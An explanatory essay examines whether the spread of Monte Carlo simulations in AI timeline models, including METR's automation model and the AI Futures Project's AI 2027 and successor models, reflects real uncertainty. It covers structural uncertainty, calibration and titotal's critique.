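# Does the Monte Carlo spread of AI risk and timeline models measure real uncertainty?

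## What a Monte Carlo forecast is and what its spread could mean

Monte Carlo simulation is a way to work out what a mathematical model implies when nobody knows the exact values of its inputs. The modeller chooses probability distributions for the inputs, runs the model many times with new values drawn from those distributions, and collects the results. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam conceived the method, which is named after the casino, and engineers have long used it for work such as assessing the risks of nuclear power plants. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI will take over research and engineering work, or how likely AI is to cause some harm.

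The public usually sees the result as a single percentage, such as a 70% chance that some milestone arrives by January 2030. That percentage is the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by then. The spread is how far apart the results of the runs are, and forecasters give it as a standard deviation or as an interval such as the middle 90% of results. Whether the spread measures how uncertain the real date is depends on what went into the runs.

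### From equations to a percentage

A small model is enough to follow the procedure from end to end. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa for an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the work of AI research and development. It rests on two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

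f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power contribute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1, and E is the level of capability at which AI can do half the tasks.

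The equations form a feedback loop. Better software raises f, and human researchers then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which is why the first equation divides L by 1 − f. This speeds up research, so software improves faster still. A higher β weakens the feedback by making each further gain in software harder. The remaining constant, v, sets how quickly automation increases as capability grows.

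Nobody knows the values of β or v. Kwa lets β range from 0.3 to 1, 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2, and the automated share in January 2026 from a quarter to a half, and describes the values as "basically educated guesses". Each range becomes a triangular distribution, in which probability rises in a straight line from zero at one end to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the other. Other modellers prefer distributions with no fixed limits. For AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, one forecaster estimated how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as a superhuman coder. The forecaster gave a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) whose middle 80% ran from one month of work to 1,200 years.

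In each run, the computer draws one value for each input, steps the equations forward through time, and records the year in which f passes 0.99. After many runs, the modeller sorts the years into a histogram and reads off statistics such as the median, which in Kwa's case falls in late 2032, or the share of runs that end before some date. If f passed 0.99 before January 2033 in 5,300 of 10,000 runs, the headline would be "53% by 2033".

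Varying all the inputs at once, instead of one at a time, matters because some results occur only with a combination of input values. In the METR model, a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and a high β.

### Numerical error

Two people who run the same model with the same distributions will get slightly different percentages because their random draws differ. If a share p of n independent runs ends in the event, the random draws give that share a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 50% result from 10,000 runs, this is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. It would be about eight points with 40 runs and a twentieth of a point with a million.

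Rare outcomes take more runs to estimate precisely. If an event happens in 1% of 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the estimate itself. The meteorologist Tim Palmer considered the same problem when designing weather forecasts in the 1980s. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, Palmer (2018) recalls that estimating probabilities without large sampling errors, especially for extreme events, took 30 or more runs, at a time when each run required a lot of computing.

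More runs reduce only this error. A FutureLearn course illustrates this with someone who does not know that a die has six faces and models one with five, numbered 1 to 5. As the number of simulated rolls grows, the average gets closer to 3, but a real die averages 3.5. The phrase "based on 10,000 simulations" therefore indicates arithmetic precision, and the forecast can still be wrong by years.

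### Chance, inputs and equations

A forecast can be years off because of chance or because of ignorance. Chance variation is the randomness that would remain even if the modeller had the right equations and inputs. For example, a laboratory might happen to find a new method in one year and not in another. Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* describes a coin-flip exercise that shows how ignorance differs. People asked for the odds of heads before a flip answer 50–50, and they give the same answer after the flip if the coin is hidden from them, even though nothing random is left. Statisticians call the uncertainty before the flip aleatory and the uncertainty after it epistemic.

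*A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) makes the usual distinction between two kinds of uncertainty in a model. Parametric uncertainty is about which input values are right, given the model's equations. Structural uncertainty is about whether the equations themselves have the right form and include everything that matters.

An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation samples parametric uncertainty, and only for the inputs the modeller chooses to vary. Kwa's equations contain no random term, so the same inputs always give the same date. Every run uses the same schedule for computing power and the same schedule for research labour, which doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. No run reaches full automation, because f approaches 1 but never equals it. Kwa chose this to be conservative, and that may well be sensible, but assumptions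 that are the same in every run add nothing to the spread.

Some simulations include chance events. Microsimulations, which follow a population person by person, draw births, moves and deaths at random, so repeated runs with the same inputs give different outcomes. *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) separates this variation from errors in the estimated inputs and from the choice of model. A modeller can also turn part of a structural question into a parametric one by writing a more general equation and randomly drawing the number that selects its form, but some structural uncertainty remains. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), an analysis of uncertainty in risk assessment, places event, parameter and model uncertainty inside a formal analysis and adds two levels outside it, one for the inadequacies that modellers acknowledge and one for those they do not know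 about.

### How the pieces add up

The cost of running only one set of equations can be put in figures. Let Y be the quantity to forecast and M the model, treated as something uncertain in its own right. The law of total variance, a standard identity of probability theory, then reads:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|M)] + Var(E[Y|M])

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first term on the right is the average variance within a model, and the second is the variance between the models' central forecasts.

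Suppose two models of the same milestone seem equally credible. One model's runs centre on 2028 and the other's on 2034, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The average variance within a model is 2² = 4. The two centres each lie 3 years from their midpoint, 2031, so the variance between the models is 3² = 9. The total variance is 13, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 years. A forecaster who had built only one of these models would report 2 years, and more runs would only make that figure more precise. The choice of model also affects the probability of reaching the milestone by a given date. If each model's results follow a bell curve, 84% of the early model's runs fall before the start of 2030, compared with 2% of the late model's and 43% of the two pooled equally.

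Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, pointed out that the common practice of picking one best structure and treating it as correct amounts to setting the second term to zero. His main example is a 1980 forecast of oil prices, for which a working group at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. The group's report concentrated on one "reference" scenario, under which the models implied a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of roughly $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13.

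Draper later added the uncertainty that the range had left out. He gave each scenario a probability, allowed for ordinary forecasting error within each model, and merged 100,000 random draws into one distribution. The standard deviation rose from $8 across the models in the reference scenario to about $30. Of the total variance of 895, differences between scenarios supplied 354, differences between models within a scenario 363, and forecasting error 178. The wider distribution was much better, and Draper argues that it would have led investors to hedge. But its 1st percentile was about $14, and the real price was still just below that. Draper also chose the scenario weights himself, and he had to choose the size of the forecasting error because the working group had not tried to assess it.

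The result therefore depends on which models are on the list. Draper's other example concerns the rubber O-rings that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He fitted six equations to O-ring damage on earlier flights, all launched at 53°F or above. Five of the curves nearly coincided over the recorded temperatures, but they gave quite different risks at 31°F, the temperature forecast for launch day. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, repeated the analysis with 24 equations and somewhat different approximations. The variance of the estimated risk rose from 0.047 to 0.116, and most of it now came from differences between the models.

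Nobody can list every possible model. Draper calculates that for only ten yes-or-no observations, the set of all possible models already has more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many to choose among using the data. Every analyst therefore gives most conceivable models a probability of zero. An error that all the listed models share appears in neither term of the law.

### Calibration, coverage and underdispersion

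Even if no one can list everything a spread omits, we can compare spreads with what happens. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. For forecasts of a number or a date, the most convenient check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to software for scoring forecasts, states that the central 50% intervals should contain around half of the observed values and the 90% intervals around nine in ten.

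An ensemble, which is a set of model runs that differ in starting state, inputs or equations, is underdispersed when its spread is too small for the errors it makes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) defines this precisely, using the share of each forecast's probability that lay at or below the value that occurred. If a forecast gave 30% to dates up to the true one, the number is 0.3. For calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity, these numbers scatter evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. When the spread is too small, true values fall in the tails too often, so the numbers cluster near 0 and 1 and their variance exceeds 1/12. Forecast ranges that miss the true value too often do not by themselves establish underdispersion, because forecasts that are always too early also miss, but their numbers gather at one end.

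A useful forecast must be informative as well as calibrated. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated but of little use to anyone planning a picnic. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) therefore follows the rule of making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as calibration allows.

All of this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which is one reason weather forecasters encountered the problem first. They issue forecasts every day and learn the outcomes within days. They also had a pressing reason to run ensembles, because the atmosphere is chaotic and a small error in its measured starting state can grow until it ruins the forecast. According to Palmer, Britain's Met Office began in November 1985 what was probably the world's first real-time ensemble forecast from atmospheric models, with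 seven runs. Early on, a colleague added random noise to a model's starting state, but the model damped the noise instead of amplifying it, and the runs stayed too close together. Palmer writes that such underdispersiveness "has dogged ensemble forecasting ever since", and *SimCast-S2S* (2026) still finds it in two current systems for forecasting rain and snow weeks ahead.

AI forecasting has no comparable record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. A single 70% forecast cannot be used to test calibration, because it is compatible with either outcome.

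### Two ways to read the same figure

A reader can take "70% by January 2030" as the probability of the real event. People could then bet or plan on that figure, and a long series of such figures should be calibrated. This reading depends on more than the simulation. The input distributions have to reflect what people actually know, and anything the equations leave out has to be unimportant or accounted for in some other way.

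The same figure can also describe the model, in which case it means that 70% of the draws produce the event by January 2030 with these equations and input distributions. Apart from numerical error, this is true, and nothing that happens in 2030 could refute it. Such a description can still show which inputs matter most. Kwa gave the exact input values in the METR note little thought and so puts little weight on its exact dates, but the runs still show that β and v move the median date most and that the other inputs have modest effects.

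Forecasters sometimes publish both kinds of number side by side. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which maintains a much larger timeline model, reported that its model gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 there would be an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought that was too confident and gave a personal forecast of 60%, partly because of "unknown unknowns".

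## What AI timeline models vary and what they hold fixed

Fixed assumptions add nothing to a forecast's spread, so a reader who wants to judge that spread has to list the numbers in the model, separate those drawn at random from those that stay the same, find out who chose the ranges, and look for outcomes that no draw can produce. The AI Futures Project's timeline models, the smallest of which fits on one line, are good ones to practise on because the group publishes its reasoning and has answered a critic in detail.

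### A model with three inputs

The milestone in this model is again the Automated Coder (AC), the project's name for an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. The model forecasts when the AC will arrive using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 2x means they work twice as fast, and 1x means AI makes no difference.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is u today and the doubling time is d months, the added part after t months is (u − 1) × 2^(t/d). AC arrives when this reaches U − 1, where U is the uplift that corresponds to AC. Solving for t gives:

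months to AC = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by the doubling time d gives the wait in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the uplift at AC. The added part of the uplift (the uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from the forecast's release in mid-August 2026 gives an AC date of May 2028.

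The evidence for these estimates is uneven. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. He also had a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic where employees' answers averaged 4x.

The doubling time comes largely from the same surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but if they always overstate the part above 1x by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Kokotajlo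 settled on 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

Changing one input at a time, with the others at Kokotajlo's medians, shows how much each one matters:

| Input changed | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today 1.04x | 44 | end of April 2030 |
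| Uplift at AC 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift, u, moves the date most, because the formula uses u − 1. Going from 2x to 1.04x roughly halves the uplift, but it cuts u − 1 from 1 to 0.04, and the trend needs 4.6 more doublings to make up the difference. Raising the finishing line, U, would delay AC as much only if U were 476x. U is the most speculative of the three numbers, yet it has a modest effect compared with today's uplift, which someone could in principle measure. Kokotajlo regards 1.04x as something like a lower bound, so few draws should fall near it, but the late end of the spread depends heavily on how many do.

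A table like this one doesn't show how the inputs interact. Each extra month of doubling time delays AC by 4.2 months if current uplift is 2x, and by 8.9 months if it is 1.04x. With a low uplift and a doubling time of 8 months, AC would take almost six years. How often a simulation includes such cases depends on whether the modeller lets the two inputs vary independently.

Some outcomes cannot occur in any run. If u is above 1 and U is above u, every run reaches AC on a definite date. Uplift never levels off at 10x, and it never falls. The doubling time doesn't lengthen when companies run short of chips or shorten when AI speeds up AI research. If AI gives engineers no uplift, the formula divides by zero. The project's forecasts are also conditional on AI progress being as fast as technically feasible, so the spread doesn't include the possibility that a law delays AC by three years.

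### The AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model that accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025 has many more inputs. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built it to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

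The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In each run, the model calculates how many times the horizon must double, converts the doublings into months, and adds time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough. It then shortens the total because AI speeds up research along the way, and subtracts a little because companies' internal AI models are better than their released ones.

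These are the main inputs, with medians first and the middle 80% in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Time horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | sampled |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | sampled |
| Chance that doublings get shorter, stay equal, get longer | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | sampled |
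| Size of that change per doubling | 10% | 10% | fixed |
| Time to become fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | sampled |
| Lead of internal models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | sampled |
| Research speed-up from a superhuman coder | 8.5x (2.5x to 40x) | 5.5x (2x to 20x) | sampled |
| Software's share of AI progress in 2024 | half | half | fixed |

The times are working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. With Lifland's medians, the horizon must grow from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours, which takes 16.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

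months = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

For equal doublings this becomes simply T × n. The next table applies the formula to Lifland's median and to both ends of his range for the horizon needed, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and before any speed-up from AI:

| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28 months | 42 months | 64 months |
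| 10 years | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 years | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

If each doubling is shorter than the last, Lifland's range for the horizon changes the result by only 13 months, even though its upper end is 14,400 times its lower end. Jurkovic's median is about 80 times lower than Lifland's, which changes the result by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time and by less than 8 if doublings shrink. The first doubling time has a much larger effect because it multiplies the whole result. With shrinking doublings and a 10-year horizon, raising it from 2.5 to 9 months moves the result from 20 to 74 months. The choice of curve matters as much. Doublings lengthen in one run in ten, and those runs produce many of the very late dates.

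The speed-up from AI then shortens all these times. On Lifland's median, software research starts at about 1.1 times its 2024 pace and reaches 8.5 times that pace when the superhuman coder arrives. Computing power supplies the other half of progress, and AI doesn't accelerate it. For equal doublings and a 10-year horizon, the total at the 2024 pace is 77 months, including the 4 months for cost and speed. In the published code, the speed-up cuts this by about three years, to about 40 months, although there was almost no direct evidence for this part of the model.

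Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. The authors fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation draws the starting date from ranges the forecasters chose. The middle 80% of Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

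The gaps are judgements too. For the time AI would need to learn to work without ready-made tests and clear feedback, Lifland multiplied three rough ranges together, using an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to get the result. The median was 6 months, and the middle 80% ran from 0.8 to 45 months. Another gap, for unknown unknowns, has a median of 5.5 months and can only push the date later. The simulation draws the gaps with a correlation fixed at 0.7 in every run, so a run with one long gap tends to have others. This widens the spread. For six quantities that vary equally, a correlation of 0.7 makes the standard deviation of their sum about 2.1 times what it would be if they were independent.

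Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch supplied a third set of inputs for this method. Their median estimate of how long AI would take to learn to work without feedback was 18 months, compared with Lifland's 6 and Jurkovic's 3, and they gave longer estimates for most of the other gaps. The same equations gave a median date of 2032 with FutureSearch's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2027 with Jurkovic's. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* puts the company's overall median, which also allows for factors outside the model, at 2033.

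### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of this model, focusing on the time-horizon method. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and answered the critique point by point that December in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's most striking objection concerns the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. In the formula above, r^n vanishes as n grows, which leaves T / (1 − r), or ten times the first doubling time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029, and neither the starting horizon nor the horizon needed affects that date.

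If AI had started with a horizon of one millisecond instead of 15 minutes, it would need almost 20 more doublings, but on this curve it would reach a 10-year horizon after 44 months instead of 37. If every doubling took the same time, the lower start would delay the 10-year horizon by more than seven years. The date varies more across the whole simulation, because the first doubling time varies. The middle 80% of first doubling times put the point where the horizon becomes infinite between 25 and 90 months after the start.

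The authors reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. On their view, the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. An AI with a one-millisecond horizon would be much further back on the same curve, where a doubling takes about three years if we extend the 10% rule backwards. This answers the millisecond example well and makes the curve coherent. It also means that anyone who changes either the starting horizon or the first doubling time in the simulation has to adjust the other by hand. The point at which the horizon becomes infinite still depends entirely on T and r.

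The lack of a range for r therefore matters. titotal complained that the April model fixed both r and the starting horizon, and the published list of inputs confirms this. The authors reply that a range for the starting horizon is reasonable but wouldn't change much. They are right, because halving or doubling the starting horizon moves the date by at most 4.5 months if every doubling takes the same time. Changing r has a larger effect. Reaching Lifland's 10-year horizon takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 28 months if each is 15% shorter.

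Lifland had given r a range in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson, and reported that this moved the median by only a month. But the median is a poor measure of the effect, because letting r vary makes some runs earlier and others later, which can widen the spread while barely moving the median. Together, Lifland's May changes moved the late end of the middle 80% of runs from 2039 to 2052.

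The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's past measurements, depending on which data one is willing to discount, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The forecasters agree that many curves fit. They also withdrew one of their original arguments, that progress was accelerating because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, so if anything they weaken the case for acceleration.

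They did not withdraw the curve, though, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because there is no longest task it can do. If companies can build such an AI with finite computing power and research, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some stage, because an exponential never reaches infinity. They add that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI with enough skill for a one-year task may need little more for a two-year one.

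This is a fair argument for some acceleration if one measures horizons by how long tasks take humans. It doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. In *Response to titotal’s critique*, Lifland describes estimating the relative difficulty of various doublings without looking at what the answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied an r of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with an r of 0.93 and after 15 months with an r of 0.7. No single r matches both judgements. The authors say they remain highly uncertain about the form of the curve, but they kept it because they found nothing better that was equally simple.

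titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it could reproduce the past. It implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier, which contradicted the authors' own estimates. The cause turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant the computer to interpolate the part of the speed-up that AI adds, as the three-input model does, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1x and one of 8.5x, the intended method gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87x, while the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06x. In the earlier example, correcting this lengthens 40 months to about 50.

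Over all runs, the correction moved the median by nine months. The corrected model fits past time horizons better when the curve accelerates, but worse when every doubling takes the same time. The authors attributed the better fit largely to luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publication. They conceded that a widely shared graph of rising time horizons did not come from the simulation, and later found a separate bug in it.

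The changes prompted by titotal and Johnson, together with a few small ones of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The largest of the May changes, which added 13 months, was a new equation to account for software improvements getting harder to find. The new median was still well inside the original middle 80%, which ran from October 2025 to 2039. But the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the figure that mattered most to readers of the scenario, fell from about 55% to about 30%. Random sampling can't explain a drop that large, because with the 5,000 runs Lifland used to compare versions, a figure of 55% has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points.

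titotal and the authors still disagree about what such a model is for. titotal thinks people should not base important decisions on a model backed by neither strong theory nor testing against data, and that extra complexity makes this one worse. The authors say that the alternative is intuition alone, and that anyone who leaves out an important factor just has to adjust for it by guesswork afterwards. But they agree "to some extent" with titotal's argument that even these wide intervals severely understate the uncertainty.

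### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which does not use RE-Bench. Its simulations begin in 2012, so that anyone can compare the early part of a run with what happened.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power needed to match an AI's performance using the training methods of a reference date. It equals the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it rises when a company buys more chips or its researchers find better methods. As it rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. Different tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the tasks that still need humans limit the gains from automating the others.

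Coding labour and computing power for experiments together determine how much experimenting the company can do. The model multiplies this by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to get research effort R. Software efficiency S then improves at the rate:

S′ = R × S^(1 − β)

The factor S^(1 − β) is the same as in METR's simpler model, and the feedback loop is similar. More efficient software raises effective compute and so automates more coding.

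These equations apply throughout, but different parts of them matter at different times. Until AC arrives, progress depends mainly on how fast AI takes over coding. From then until the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), it depends more on research taste. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The model measures taste in standard deviations. A top human researcher gets about 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median one, and AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, eventually passing the human range.

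Progress from there to superintelligence depends heavily on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed can come sooner than the last without more chips or better coding. This happened in 38% of runs with Lifland's inputs. No one has observed research taste many standard deviations above the human median, so the runs vary the slope of that relationship without testing whether it holds.

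The sampled inputs include the doubling time of the time horizon, how much that doubling time changes from one doubling to the next, the horizon that corresponds to AC, and the rate at which AI's research taste improves. Some ranges are very wide. One input is how much faster research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no extra computing power, and its middle 90% runs from 2 to 201 times. The model also links some inputs, so research taste tends to improve quickly in runs where coding ability does.

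Other assumptions are the same in every run. The company divides its computing power between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. Progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. AI does not speed up chip design or manufacture, and the forecasters think this assumption makes the last stage too slow in many runs.

This model uses the time horizon only to determine how much effective compute AC requires, whereas the AI 2027 model extrapolated it from start to finish. The shape of the time horizon curve still matters greatly. When the model came out, Kokotajlo's inputs put AC in 2029. Replacing the accelerating curve with equal doublings, and changing nothing else, moved it to 2034.

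Comparing the two models gives some idea of what the older one's spread missed. With Lifland's median inputs and the accelerating curve, the arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The project attributed about two of the five years to weaker speed-ups from AI before the milestone, and about one each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new estimates of the inputs. The first three causes, which account for about four of the five years, came from equations and schedules that the old simulation had not varied. The new model gave a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

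By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were dissatisfied with the time horizon, even in its reduced role, because nobody knew what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed sharply about the curve. They added two other ways to set the effective compute that AC requires, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster now weights the three methods.

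In the uplift version, the forecaster enters today's uplift and its current doubling time, and the model adjusts its curve of coding automation to match both. That curve determines the level of effective compute at which AI can do all the coding, so the forecaster doesn't have to enter the uplift at AC, as the three-input formula requires. The doubling time also shortens as AC approaches, which the three-input formula cannot reproduce.

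The August version also corrected the omission of training time. Previously, a company in the model could benefit from a software improvement without training a new AI to use it. Adding this time made very fast progress after AC less likely.

The three forecasters each enter their own ranges and then adjust the output by hand. The resulting median dates for AC are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The forecasters disagree far more about how late AC could arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it arrives by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070.

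## Setting the input ranges

A modeller fixes much of the spread before running the simulation. For each input, the modeller chooses how wide the range is, how quickly probability falls beyond its ends, and whether the input tends to be high when another one is. The AI Futures Project's three forecasters use the same equations, so their disagreement about how late AC could arrive comes from these choices and their manual adjustments.

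### People state ranges that are too narrow

Physics has one of the longest records of stated uncertainty, and its later measurements are precise enough to treat as the true values. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, used them to check old error bars. For 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958, the true value lay outside the 98% interval about 11% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed all the evidence and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4, but the modern value is 299,792, four times that error away. Physicists can get some idea of the error from the scatter of repeated readings, but a flaw in the apparatus that shifts every reading by the same amount does not show up in the scatter.

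Forecasts have been more overconfident than physical measurements. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, assumed that the real standard deviation is some multiple of the stated one, and used past records to estimate how large the multiple tends to be. The multiple is at least 1, and its probability follows the upper half of a bell curve that peaks at 1. The width of that curve, u, measures overconfidence. It was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for forecasts of energy use and population. With a u of 3, a stated 95% interval misses nearly half of the outcomes. Errors of more than five stated standard deviations happen about 15% of the time, compared with less than one in a million if errors followed a bell curve with the stated standard deviation.

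Experts do no better when asked for an interval directly. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of stock market returns from financial executives. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Campbell and Moore found that professional economic forecasters were 53% confident in their forecasts on average but were right 23% of the time.

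None of these people were forecasting AI, and the shortfall varies too much between subjects to borrow a correction factor from another field. But there is no obvious reason to expect AI forecasters to be an exception. Most of the ranges in the AI 2027 model are middle 80% intervals that one or two people estimated by judgement. Until someone has checked such intervals against outcomes, it would not be surprising if they contained the true value only half the time.

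### Ranges from six data points

Past data can replace some of the judgement, though there is often very little of it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many AI models will exceed the training compute thresholds governments use to decide which models to regulate. From 1,000 runs, they get a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above the European Union's threshold by the end of 2028. One input is the share of each year's training compute that goes into the largest model. Since 2017 this share has been between about 10% and 50%, except for 78% in 2018, which Kumar and Manning excluded as an outlier. They set the input range at 5% to 50%. They acknowledge that they often have only six data points to calibrate a 90% interval.

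Six data points give only weak support for an input range. Suppose the past values and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution. The six past values divide the number line into seven intervals, and the next value is equally likely to fall in any of them. Five of the seven lie between the lowest and highest past values, so the full range of the record has a 5/7, or 71%, chance of containing the next value. Reaching 90% would take 19 past values. Kumar and Manning extended the lower end of their range, which raises the chance, but they also dropped the outlier, which lowers it. Assuming that the distribution stays the same is also generous in this field.

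Averaging can also hide a disagreement between estimates. For the yearly growth in computing power, Kumar and Manning had two estimates, 6.3x from past data and 3.4x from another forecast. They gave the second three times the weight of the first, which makes 4.1x, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The higher estimate is then 4.4 standard deviations from the centre, so practically no draw comes near it, although they gave it a quarter of the weight. If they had instead drawn one of the two estimates at random for each run, with the same weights, the standard deviation would have been about 1.3.

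Their 90% intervals contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but the ranges came largely from those same years. This makes the match weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks, though they consider it strong.

### What METR's intervals include

AI forecasters measure few inputs as carefully as the time horizon. METR gives each AI about 230 software tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

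p = σ(b × (log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes skilled humans time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR puts an interval around h by a method described in Alexander Barry's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the fitted horizons gives the interval.

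Resampling only the attempts would make the intervals far too narrow, because an AI that fails a task once usually fails it every time. All of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Resampling the tasks as well shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR included, and Barry thinks this choice matters more than anything else. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks and about 7 hours on those METR has kept private.

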